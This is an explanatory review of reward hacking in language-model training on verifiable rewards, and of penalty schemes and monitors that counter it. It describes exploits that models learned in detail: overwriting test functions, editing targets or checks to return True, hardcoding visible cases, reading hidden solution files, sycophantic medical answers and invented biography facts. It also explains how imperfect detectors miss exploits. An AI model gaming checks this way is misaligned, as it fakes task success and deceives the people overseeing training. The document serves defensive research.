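# Penalties and other methods against reward hacking in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

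## How training on automatically checked answers goes wrong, and how that is measured

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on scores that a program computes by checking the model's answers. The program, called the verifier, may compare a number with the known solution to a math problem or run the model's code against a set of tests. No person has to read the answers, so the method is cheap to run at large scale, and it has become a central part of training models that reason at length before they answer.

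RLVR relies on the assumption that an answer that passes the check also does the task. Ordinary programming mistakes can make that assumption false. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives two examples from code: a verifier that runs only the tests the model can see, and one that accepts printed output as proof of a correct program. Such a flaw is called a loophole, and a model that uses one to earn reward without doing the task is reward hacking. Learning to reward hack can also affect how a model behaves outside the training tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding benchmarks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings.

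Developers can close some loopholes once they find them. To guard against the rest, including those they have not found, they can change the training, for example by lowering the reward for suspicious answers or excluding those answers. Judging these methods requires some understanding of how a score changes a model and what would count as evidence that a method worked.

### From a test result to a change in the model

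A programming exercise might ask for a function that returns the median of all the numbers in two sorted lists. The model writes the function, and the verifier runs it on cases with known answers. For example, the function must return 2 for the lists [1, 3] and [2]. The verifier returns a reward of 1 if every case is correct and 0 otherwise. Each complete response is called a rollout. The training program samples many rollouts for the same exercise because learning depends on comparing them.

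A common algorithm for making that comparison is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced to train its DeepSeekMath model. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the central quantity as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

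This is the advantage of rollout i, the number of standard deviations by which its reward lies above or below the group's average. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that rollout again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage, so GRPO does not separate the line of code that earned the reward from the boilerplate around it. The update is usually limited by a cap on how much a single step gains from shifting a token's probability, and by a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

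Training most strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one rollout passes, its advantage rises to +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

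The formula doesn't take into account how a rollout obtained its reward. If the only successful rollout in a group of sixteen passed by disabling the tests, it receives the advantage of +3.87, so training makes disabling the tests more likely and makes the fifteen rollouts that failed without cheating slightly less likely.

### What counts as an exploit

Khalifa and colleagues distinguish a proxy reward, which is 1 if the verifier passes the rollout, from a true reward, which is 1 if the rollout solves the problem as originally posed. They train on the proxy reward alone and compute the true reward separately. An exploit is a rollout with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0, and the hack rate is the share of rollouts that are exploits.

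Because this definition depends only on outcomes, it also covers answers that few people would call cheating. Khalifa and colleagues give an example from LeetCode, a website of programming problems. A model's program sensibly sorts a list and then caps each element, but it never sets the first element to 1, so it is wrong even though it passes every visible test. They class this as a bug. When they look for hacking on ordinary coding benchmarks, they use a second model to separate answers like this one from answers that copy the expected outputs.

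*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which 25–28.5% of the tasks checked accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then trained two groups of small models on 250 Python exercises, using the original tests to reward one group, about three per task, and roughly a hundred newer tests per task to reward the other. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow over 400 steps, and the group trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead on held-out problems. The models, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, seem to have kept making errors they already made before training.

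A model can also fool a verifier with a general trick that involves no tampering. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) set puzzles in which some toy trains run east and others west, and the model must state the rule that separates them, for instance that trains with a red car go east. Several models trained with RLVR instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which a verifier accepts if it checks only the east and west labels. A stricter check renames the trains and tests the answer again, which exposes the list because only a real rule still works. The researchers also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. From around step 250, the copy trained with the label check earned more reward than the stricter check would have given, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. For the copy trained with the stricter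 check, the gap stayed near zero.

The shortcut spread in one experiment while the errors stayed flat in the other, probably because only the shortcut could be reused. Listing names works on every train puzzle, so each success makes the next more likely, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests earns reward only on its own exercise. Overwriting the tests can be reused in the same way as listing names.

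### The overwrite-tests environment

Much of the evidence on penalties comes from small environments with one known loophole, where researchers can count exploits exactly. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) builds one from medium and hard LeetCode problems. The model is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which answers without writing out its reasoning. Each prompt states that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but not that a model can replace the real `run_tests()` by defining its own. Researchers could leave this loophole by accident if they define the tests in a block of code that runs before the model's answer.

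A rollout earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for format, which in the later version of the environment means that the code compiles. An honest solution and an exploit therefore both earn 3.5, and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. The researchers run the real tests separately and sort every rollout into one of five categories. The rewards below assume the code compiles.

| Category | Passes the real tests | Defines `run_tests()` | Passes its own version | Reward |
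|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | – | 3.5 |
| Correct, with attempted hack | yes | yes | yes | 3.5 |
| Exploit | no | yes | yes | 3.5 |
| Attempted hack | yes or no | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | no | no | – | 0.5 |

The second row covers rollouts that solve the problem and also overwrite the tests. These rollouts are not exploits, but rewarding them still makes overwriting more common.

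Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps with the loophole open, its hack rate was about 79%, and in another 14% of responses it gave a correct answer but overwrote the tests anyway. *Steering RL Training* reports three runs for each condition, each with a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the problems). The hacking took hold after about 80 to 100 steps. This delay makes sense because a step uses 256 rollouts, so at the starting rate an attempt turns up about once in four or five steps, and most attempts are on different problems. Once a few attempts succeed, the advantage formula gives them positive advantages, so training makes hacking more likely.

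Some of the model's replacements for the test function contained only a `return`. Others printed the results without checking them, hardcoded the answers to a few cases and tested only those, or defined a comparison helper that never raised an error.

The model does not seem to have merely mistaken the mention of `run_tests()` for a request to write it, because the rate of hacking was near zero before training and about 0% in models trained on the same problems without the loophole. The researchers also tried a prompt that explained that the function raises an error if any test fails. The model still learned to hack, but at a rate of only about 21%, in a single run. The 79% rate therefore evidently depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model.

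A year later, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reported the larger study in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained for 400 steps with ten seeds per condition, again with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt at each step. All the untreated runs on the standard problem set ended in reward hacking. For the final evaluation, they replaced the function name `run_tests` with one of eleven others, such as `verify_answer`, so that a model that had only memorised one name would not count as a hacker.

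### Countdown-Code

The environment of Khalifa and colleagues uses the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. The model receives two files, `solution.py` with the puzzle and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` with the checking function, and must return both. It can edit the puzzle and the check. The reward depends on whether the returned test passes, plus a basic score for format. Because the original numbers and target are on record, the true reward takes very little computation, and a rollout can pass without solving the original puzzle only if the model has altered a file.

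Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended at a hack rate of about 60%, and it always hacked by changing the target number. For example, given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, it tried several sums, failed, and changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

The other six improved at the actual game. The researchers also tried training models, before reinforcement learning, to imitate worked answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They kept only the 15,599 answers that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were exploits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, now learned to hack during the same reinforcement learning. Its hack rate peaked at 80–90% during training and was 96.3% in the final evaluation. It used a different exploit,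 rewriting the checking function to return True. Llama-3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero even after the imitation training.

The true reward stopped rising in some models at about the time the exploits appeared, and it fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as hacking spread. The measured hacking rate depends on how the model's outputs are sampled. The 96.3% rate comes from always taking the most probable next token. With ordinary random sampling, the same model hacked in 85.0% of cases.

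### Medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues added two environments in which the exploit is a kind of bad answer and involves no code. In the medical-chat environment, Qwen3-4B answers patients' questions, each of which comes with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis. The suggested diagnosis is wrong in half the cases. The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. It learns the exploit, which is to endorse the patient's wrong diagnosis, even though a correct answer would earn twice as much.

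In the biography environment, the model writes one paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for detail (the number of checkable claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of those claims that Wikipedia supports) and writing quality. The weight on detail is doubled, and the model exploits this loophole by inventing facts. A biography counts as an exploit when its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness score is below 0.20.

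Both environments use ten seeds, with 400 steps for medical chat and 200 for biographies. Calling them RLVR is somewhat loose, since language models check the answers, but they test whether a method that works on test-overwriting also works on failures where exploits and poor answers are not clearly distinct. The untrained model already gives some sycophantic answers to medical questions, so the useful measure there is the change in the hack rate, not the number of runs in which hacking appears.

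### What a fair test needs

Two measurements matter at the end of training: the hack rate with the loophole still open, and legitimate performance, which is the share of tasks the model truly solves with the loophole closed. Both are needed because a method can lower the hack rate by ruining the model, since a model that writes nothing never hacks. Wong and colleagues found that responses collapsed in 12 of their 670 training runs, some into blank space or garbled text and others into trivial programs that made no attempt at the problem. They therefore count a run as hacked if exploits outnumber correct answers or if the share of correct answers drops below half of the untrained model's.

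The loophole has to be closed for the second measurement because a model that overwrites the tests on every problem may still be able to solve some of them. Countdown-Code measures true reward on rollouts in which the model can still edit the files, so a fall in true reward may mean that the model has lost the ability to solve the problems or only that it has stopped using it.

Even a performance score that looks sound can make hacked models seem successful if it is read alone. In the biography environment, performance is the sum of the three scores at equal weight, minus a deduction for overly simple prose. Untreated hacking raised it from 0.96 to 1.46. Detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, but correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Models trained without the loophole reached 0.37 for detail and 0.49 for correctness.

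Interpreting the results of a countermeasure requires three comparisons. The model before training gives the starting levels of hacking and skill. A control trained on the same tasks without the loophole shows what ordinary learning would have achieved, which reveals whether a method that blocks hacking also blocks learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of a different hackable coding environment, uses a version with all the loopholes patched for this purpose. An untreated control, with the loophole open and no countermeasure, shows whether there was any hacking to prevent. In Countdown-Code, six of the eight models never took up hacking under reinforcement learning alone, so a useless penalty would have appeared to work perfectly on any of those six.

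In *Steering RL Training*, most runs with a countermeasure ended either clean or with a breakout to a hack rate of 40–60%, so the average hack rate doesn't describe a typical run. A mean of 15% over three seeds can be two clean models and one that hacks nearly half the time, and a developer who trains a single model will get one or the other. The share of runs that break out is a better statistic, but estimating it takes many runs. Zero breakouts in three runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true breakout rate as high as 63%. For five runs the limit is 45%, and for ten it is 26%. *Shallow Beliefs* uses four or five runs per condition. The three-seed results of 2025 can therefore show that a method fails, but they can hardly show that it is reliable. Even ten clean runs are compatible with a method that fails one time in five.

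Hack rates from different studies are also hard to compare because their denominators differ. Wong and colleagues divide by all responses. When Khalifa and colleagues test their models on other coding benchmarks, they divide by only the responses that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any would appear not to hack. That reasoning is sound, but the smaller denominator gives a higher rate for the same behaviour.

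### Environments with planted exploits

Counting exploits is easy when a researcher has built a single loophole into a simple task. In longer tasks, where a model takes many steps using files and tools, people or other models usually have to read the record and judge it, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this judging by planting exploits in a set of text games, such as a hidden file with the answer or a bug in the game's source code. A wrapper program logs every use of them. Across twelve models, an average of 17.2% of the records contained a hack. Hacking rates varied greatly with the type of loophole. GPT-5.4-mini never opened the hidden answer file but exploited the planted bugs in 40% of cases.

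*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the idea to 89 realistic command-line tasks, each with an extra folder that holds the reference solution and the tests. With no warning in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. The researchers treat such rates as lower bounds, because an agent that finds a flaw nobody planted counts as clean. The rates also measure something slightly different from exploits as defined above, because a flag records that the agent opened a file, and the agent may still have solved the task by its own work.

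Both studies tested finished models. During training, the same flags could serve as a detector, the component that marks rollouts as exploits. They would catch every use of a planted loophole but miss all other loopholes.

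## Choosing the reward for a caught exploit

When a detector flags a rollout as an exploit, the developer must decide what the rollout earns instead of the full reward. The options are a discount, parity with a wrong answer, or a reward below a wrong answer. In the overwrite-tests environment, for example, a rollout that passes earns 3.5 and one that fails earns 0.5. With a discount, a caught exploit could earn 2.0. With parity it would earn 0.5, and with the third option it would earn less than 0.5.

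The reward for a caught exploit is negative in the strict sense only if it is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. Its sign doesn't matter, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. In the overwrite-tests environment, for example, a reward of 0.2 for a caught exploit is negative in this sense because a failure earns more.

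Researchers use "penalty" and "negative reward" loosely, so it is safer to look at the reward values. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on similar coding and medical environments, lists penalising caught rollouts and negatively rewarding them as separate methods. Wong and colleagues give "negative reward" as an example of an intervention, although a caught exploit in their standard setup keeps a reward of 0.5.

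| Study | Honest solution | Wrong answer | Caught exploit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | parity |
| Wong and colleagues, standard penalty | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | parity |
| Wong and colleagues, half penalty | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | discount |
| Wong and colleagues, double penalty | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | below a wrong answer |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 | discount |

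### Parity with a perfect detector

Parity gives a caught exploit the same reward as any other wrong answer. If the detector makes no mistakes, this has almost the same effect as closing the loophole, because the detector catches every exploit and honest answers keep their rewards.

*Steering RL Training* tested this by using the results of the real tests as the detector and subtracting 3.0 from the reward for every exploit. The hack rate over three runs ended at about 0%, the same as before training, compared with 79% in the untreated runs. Leaving the exploits out of the update did nearly as well, at 0.9%. The paper also cites concurrent work at Anthropic, in which a penalty with a perfect detector limited how far a large model's hacking spread into wider misbehaviour.

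Surprisingly, the penalised models also solved more problems than the control models trained without the loophole (p < 0.01). The researchers tentatively suggest that models may attempt something like hacking even where no loophole exists, for instance by defining a test function under another name, which would be hard to find among so many answers. They also suggest that hacking may go along with poor reasoning in general, so discouraging hacking also improves reasoning.

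Both explanations require the model to learn something from the penalty that it does not learn in the control, but parity leaves little extra to learn. With perfect labels, nearly every rollout earns the same reward as it would with the loophole closed. The exception is a correct solution submitted with a replacement test function that it fails, which is probably rare. The control also differs in that its prompt never mentions a test function.

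Chance may account for some of the gain. The significance test compares average scores problem by problem, and each average pools thirty answers, ten from each of the three trained models. The test therefore accounts for variation between problems but not between training runs. Wong and colleagues also concluded after their larger study that no method had fully stopped hacking without affecting performance, so developers should probably not count on a gain.

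The low hack rate is easier to trust because the rewards explain it. At parity with perfect labels, an exploit never earns more than a wrong answer that compiles, so training can hardly make exploits more common.

### Discounts in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether an exploit can keep part of its reward. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the imitation training that had made it prone to hacking, and set the reward to

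$$R_{\text{penalised}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the test passes and the puzzle is solved} \\ 1-p & \text{if the test passes and the puzzle is not solved} \\ 0 & \text{if the test fails} \end{cases}$$

with p at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. At p = 1 an exploit would earn nothing and the formula would reduce to the true reward, so all three settings are discounts.

Without a penalty, the model eventually hacked almost every time. All three penalties kept the hack rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training. Prompts that forbade tampering lowered the hack rate further but made the model worse at solving the puzzles, so Khalifa and colleagues recommend penalties.

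The smallest penalty, p = 0.25, worked better than its size would suggest. With this penalty, an exploit still gets a reward of 0.75, even on a puzzle the model can't solve, where an honest attempt gets 0. Honest attempts get a higher average reward only if the model solves over three quarters of the puzzles.

Groups in which most rollouts solve the puzzle may explain this. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts solve a puzzle and the eighth is an exploit. Without a penalty, all eight earn 1 and every advantage is zero. With p = 0.25, the exploit earns slightly less than the others, but its advantage is −2.65 because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny. Even a small discount can therefore strongly discourage hacking on puzzles the model usually solves, and the effect may carry over to harder ones. Khalifa and colleagues do not test this explanation.

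The formula uses the true reward to identify exploits, which is equivalent to having a perfect detector. This is feasible in Countdown-Code because a program can compare the returned files with the originals. The researchers note that test tampering is easy to detect during training on software tasks in general. However, the developer has to know about the loophole in advance.

Without a penalty, hacking that a model learns in the game also spreads to other coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and on LeetCode problems. The model sees up to three test cases and the rest are hidden, so it can hack the task by writing code that fits only the visible cases. In one example, the task is to find the largest number below n that divides n evenly. The visible cases are 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and an unpenalised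 model wrote a function that returns 1 for every input.

On LeetCode, among Qwen3-8B's answers that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, the share that cheated rose from near zero to 0.45 during imitation training and reinforcement learning. The share reached only 0.07–0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the penalty experiment, so how common cheating becomes varies greatly between models.

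### How large a penalty must be when the detector makes mistakes

Real detectors miss some exploits and flag some honest work. A rough way to choose the size of the penalty is to compare the average reward the model would get if it always exploited the loophole with the average reward it would get if it always made an honest attempt.

Let R be the reward for passing the tests, f the reward for format, and λ (lambda) the penalty. Let q be the detector's recall, e its false-alarm rate, and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. An exploit always passes, and the detector catches it with probability q, so it earns on average

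$$f + R - q\lambda$$

An honest attempt passes with probability s and incurs the penalty by mistake with probability e, so it earns

$$f + sR - e\lambda$$

The format reward is the same on both sides and drops out. Honest attempts earn more than exploits when

$$\lambda > \frac{R(1-s)}{q-e}$$

The numerator is the extra reward from cheating, which is largest when the model is bad at the task. The denominator is how much more often the detector penalises exploits than honest work. If it flags both equally often, no penalty will favour honesty.

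Both overwrite-tests studies used a simulated detector that starts from the correct labels and flips 10% of them at random, which gives q = 0.9 and e = 0.1. With R = 3, f = 0.5 and the standard penalty of 3, the expected reward for an exploit is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. At the solve rate of about 35% that Wong and colleagues report when hacking breaks out, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25. Honest attempts have the higher expected reward if the penalty exceeds about 2.4, so a penalty of 3 leaves some margin.

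At a solve rate of 20%, the threshold is exactly 3 and both strategies earn 0.8. The model solved roughly 20% of the training problems at the start, so the standard penalty begins at the break-even point and becomes more than sufficient only as the model gets better at programming.

Wong and colleagues give the same averages of 0.8 and 1.25, but they say 1.25 includes penalties on the 10% of correct attempts that the detector wrongly flags. If the penalty fell only on those attempts, the average would be about 1.45. An average of 1.25 requires the penalty to fall on 10% of all honest attempts, right or wrong, as it does when a program flips labels at random. Honesty has the higher average reward in both cases.

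The table gives the break-even penalty for three detectors when passing is worth 3. A caught exploit can still earn more than a wrong answer if the break-even penalty is below 3, but must earn less if it is above 3.

| Solve rate | Perfect detector | q = 0.9, e = 0.1 | q = 0.7, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.88 | 3.75 |
| 35% | 1.95 | 2.44 | 4.88 |
| 20% | 2.40 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 0% | 3.00 | 3.75 | 7.50 |

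### Problems the model cannot solve

An average solve rate of 35% may combine problems the model nearly always solves with problems it never solves. GRPO compares each rollout only with other rollouts for the same problem, so only that problem's solve rate matters. When that rate is zero, GRPO compares an exploit only with wrong answers.

This requires a stricter condition. For the average exploit to earn less than f, the reward for a wrong answer that the detector does not flag, the penalty must exceed R/q, which is 3.33 for the detector with 90% recall. The bottom row of the table has a higher figure, 3.75, because it also counts wrong answers that the detector flags by mistake, which lower the average reward for honest work.

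The standard penalty of 3 meets neither version. In *Steering RL Training*, one of the three runs with this simulated detector ended in heavy hacking, which the researchers traced to an insufficient penalty. At around step 50, a few exploits slipped past the detector and raised the average reward for exploits above the average for all rollouts. By about step 100, exploits made up 20% of the batch, or about 50 rollouts. With that many exploits, their average reward settled near its expected value of 0.8, since the nine in ten that were caught earned 0.5 and the rest earned 3.5. An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5, so training kept making exploits more likely.

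For example, suppose that none of the sixteen rollouts in a group solves the problem, six are honest failures and ten are exploits, of which the detector catches nine. With a penalty of 3, the missed exploit earns 3.5 and has an advantage of +3.87. The nine caught exploits and the six honest failures each earn 0.5 and have an advantage of −0.26. The advantages of the ten exploits add up to +1.55, so on balance, training on this group teaches the model to exploit.

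*Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4, which would bring the average exploit's reward down to −0.10. In the same group, each caught exploit would earn −0.5 and have an advantage of −0.63, each honest failure would have an advantage of +0.38, and the missed exploit would still have +3.40. The advantages of the ten exploits now add up to −2.27. The group has no correct answer to reinforce, but the model can still learn from it that failing honestly is better than cheating. With parity, the model couldn't learn this even if the detector were perfect, because all sixteen rollouts would earn 0.5 and every advantage would be zero.

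The researchers calculated the penalty of 4 but did not report a training run that used it. They also warned that a larger penalty does more damage when it is mistakenly applied to answers that contain no exploit.

If the detector is good, though, the reward for a caught exploit needs to be only slightly below that for a wrong answer. When passing is worth 3, the stricter condition requires a caught exploit to score 0.33 below a failure at 90% recall and 3.0 below at 50% recall, the latter matching the double penalty. A developer who doesn't know the recall could therefore start slightly below the reward for a wrong answer and treat the need for a much larger penalty as a sign that the detector should be improved.

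### When giving up pays best

The calculation so far assumes that the model either exploits or tries honestly, but it can also do neither. A short program that compiles and makes no attempt at the problem earns the format reward, and if the detector never flags it, it earns that reward every time. An honest attempt beats it on average only if

$$sR > e\lambda$$

so the penalty has an upper limit of sR/e as well as a lower one. For a solve rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the limit is 6, which leaves room above the break-even value of 3. If the detector flags 40% of honest answers, the limit drops to 1.5. Even with perfect recall, the lower limit would then be 4, and no penalty could satisfy both conditions. In general, a workable penalty exists only when the solve rate is greater than the false-alarm rate divided by the recall.

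Wong and colleagues saw training runs fail this way. In one, they subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew with the detector's score. The model incurred the penalty steadily for about 250 steps, and nearly all the rollouts the detector flagged were honest. Then the responses collapsed, and correct answers and penalties both fell to zero, leaving only the format reward.

They attribute the collapse to the relative rewards within a group. When the detector penalises most answers in a group, most of the group's rewards are negative. A few worthless answers escape the penalty and outrank the honest failures that were penalised, so training promotes the worthless answers. One of these, a function that returned its own input, earned 0.45, while an honest failure that the detector wrongly flags earns −2.5 under the standard penalty.

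The risk of collapse grew with the size of the penalty. When the penalty was again tied to the detector's score but given double weight, 40% of runs collapsed. Wong and colleagues note that the average penalty there was close to the reward for a correct answer, so the model was trained mainly to avoid the detector. Collapse was rare across their experiments, and the upper limit is best read as a warning. It is based on the assumption that the model will find an answer the detector never flags, and many models may not.

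Expected values also don't account for chance, which matters most when exploits are still rare. If a batch contains five exploits and the detector catches each with probability 0.9, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets its full reward. The run that failed because its penalty was too small began with a few missed exploits like these. Recall and false-alarm rates also shift during training, because the answers that the detector has to judge change. The inequalities can rule out penalties that are clearly too small or too large, but they can't show that a penalty is safe.

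### What laboratories give a caught exploit

In the overwrite-tests studies, every flagged rollout loses the same amount of reward. A wrong answer flagged by mistake therefore ends with −2.5, while a caught exploit ends with 0.5. A developer can avoid this by giving every flagged rollout the same fixed reward instead of subtracting from what it earned.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a design of this kind for training on software repositories. The developers run the tests in a separate environment, so changes the model makes to its own environment do not carry over directly. If a submission passes, a second model examines the code and the verifier for signs of hacking, and a submission it classes as a successful hack earns zero. Assuming that a failed submission also earns zero, a caught hack and a failure earn the same reward (parity).

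Because the judge looks only at submissions that pass, a false alarm can cost a correct solution its reward but can't push any honest answer below a failure. The model then has nothing to gain by giving up. The condition for honest attempts to earn more on average than exploits becomes

$$s > \frac{1-q}{1-e}$$

If caught exploits get zero reward and the judge has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, honest attempts earn more reward on average than exploits on any problem that the model solves more than 11% of the time. On problems it never solves, exploits still earn more whenever the judge misses some of them. A small negative reward for caught exploits would prevent this, and if it applied only to passing submissions, few honest answers would receive it.

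A zero reward also helps the honest rollouts if the training program sets it before computing the group's average and advantages. Suppose that two of sixteen rollouts solve a problem and four exploit a loophole. If all six earn 1, each has an advantage of +1.29. If the program first sets the exploits' rewards to zero, the advantage of each honest solution rises to +2.65 and that of each exploit falls to −0.38, the same as for the failures.

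Laboratories also try to reduce the number of exploits a model can find. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes how the developers added training examples based on earlier hacking, removed leaked solutions and had an agent search the environments for exploits until it found no more. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports similar work on its environments, and its developers also drop confirmed exploits from training.

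Alibaba's Qwen Team penalizes caught exploits in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026). The task is to fix real bugs in software repositories, and the tests check only the final code, so a model can pass by looking up the fix that the project's developers published instead of working one out. A monitor checks the record of commands, network access and edits, and a rollout that matches a high-risk pattern receives a penalty on its tokens. The paper does not give the size of the penalty, so the reward for a caught rollout could be above, equal to or below the reward for a failed one.

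The team measured pass rates in an environment that the developers had already secured against known leaks. Overall, 60% of rollouts passed, compared with 41% of those that tampered with the test program and 72% of those that retrieved an existing solution. Only 4% of rollouts retrieved a solution, but training would tend to reinforce that shortcut.

The Qwen Team then compared models trained with and without the monitor, averaging their scores over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports.

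| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no flag | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The share of bugs fixed without a flagged shortcut rose by 20 points, even though the total pass rate fell by almost 8. This suggests that the model could fix many of these bugs itself but had come to look up the answers instead. A developer who tracked only the pass rate would have thought that the penalty made the model worse. However, the same monitor was used both to apply the penalty and to count the shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed would appear in the table as an honest fix.

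A copied repair may be correct, in which case it is not an exploit in the sense of passing without solving the task. The developers object to how the model got the answer. Stricter tests would not help against such shortcuts because the code works, so a developer who wants to discourage them has to lower the reward for a correct answer.

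## How reward scale and normalisation change a penalty

GRPO trains the model on advantages, which it computes by subtracting the group's mean reward from each response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A penalty changes both the mean and the standard deviation, so doubling it may barely strengthen the training signal against an exploit while weakening the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

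### The same penalty before and after normalisation

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for one problem. One solves it and gets a reward of 1, four fail without an exploit and get 0, and three use exploits that the detector catches and get x. The table gives the advantages for five values of x.

| Reward x for a caught exploit | Correct | Exploit | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
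| 1 (no penalty) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.46 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 3.15 |
| 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| −1 | 1.89 | −1.13 | 0.38 | 1.51 |
| −5 | 1.08 | −1.28 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

A 75% discount leaves the exploit with a reward of 0.25, which is still above the group's average of 0.22. Its advantage is therefore positive, and training makes the exploit slightly more likely. The advantage turns negative only when the exploit's reward drops below the average of the other rollouts, which is 0.2 here. On a problem that the model never solves, that average is 0, so no discount can make the advantage negative.

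At the other end of the table, changing the exploit's reward from −1 to −5 barely changes its advantage, which goes from −1.13 to −1.28 and can't go below −1.29 in this group however large the penalty. The larger penalty also raises the standard deviation from 0.66 to 2.54, which shrinks the gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer from 1.51 to 0.39. At x = −5 the four wrong answers have a combined advantage of 2.76 and the correct one has 1.08, so most of the positive reinforcement goes to wrong answers.

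(Some training programs use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger. It makes every number in the table about 6% smaller.)

### When no rollout solves the problem

In a group of seven wrong answers and one caught exploit, if the exploit earns less than a wrong answer, its advantage is −2.65 and each wrong answer gets +0.38, using the population standard deviation. These numbers are the same whether the penalty puts the exploit 0.01 or 100 below a wrong answer, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to that gap. Training reinforces all seven wrong answers in both cases. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in any group of K rollouts, no advantage computed with the sample standard deviation can be further from zero than (K−1)/√K, which is 2.47 for a group of eight.

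Even a tiny penalty can therefore have a large effect. If all eight rollouts are honest failures, or all eight are correct, and the detector flags one by mistake, that rollout still gets an advantage of −2.65.

Recall matters more than the break-even calculation on average rewards suggests. When a group contains one exploit and seven failures, the exploit's advantage is −2.65 if the detector catches it and +2.65 if it doesn't. The average advantage is negative only if the detector catches more than half of such exploits, and no choice of penalty lowers that threshold. The outcome is worse if the penalty only reduces a caught exploit's reward to that of a failure, because the caught exploit then gets zero advantage while a missed one still gets +2.65.

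A developer who can check only some of the rollouts might try to compensate with a larger penalty. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in Countdown-Code, where a passing rollout earned 1.2 and a well-formed failure 0.2. They checked a random 28% of the passing rollouts and lowered the reward of a caught exploit to −5.94, so that exploits would average −0.8, the reward each would get under a full check. Suppose a group has four exploits and four failures, and the check catches one exploit. The caught exploit gets an advantage of −2.42, the three missed exploits get +0.59 each, and each honest failure gets +0.17. Averaged over the possible outcomes of the random check, the net pressure on exploits in this group is about zero. In training, the hack rate over the last ten steps was 19.06% when advantages were divided by the standard deviation and 0.82% when they were not, with one run of each.

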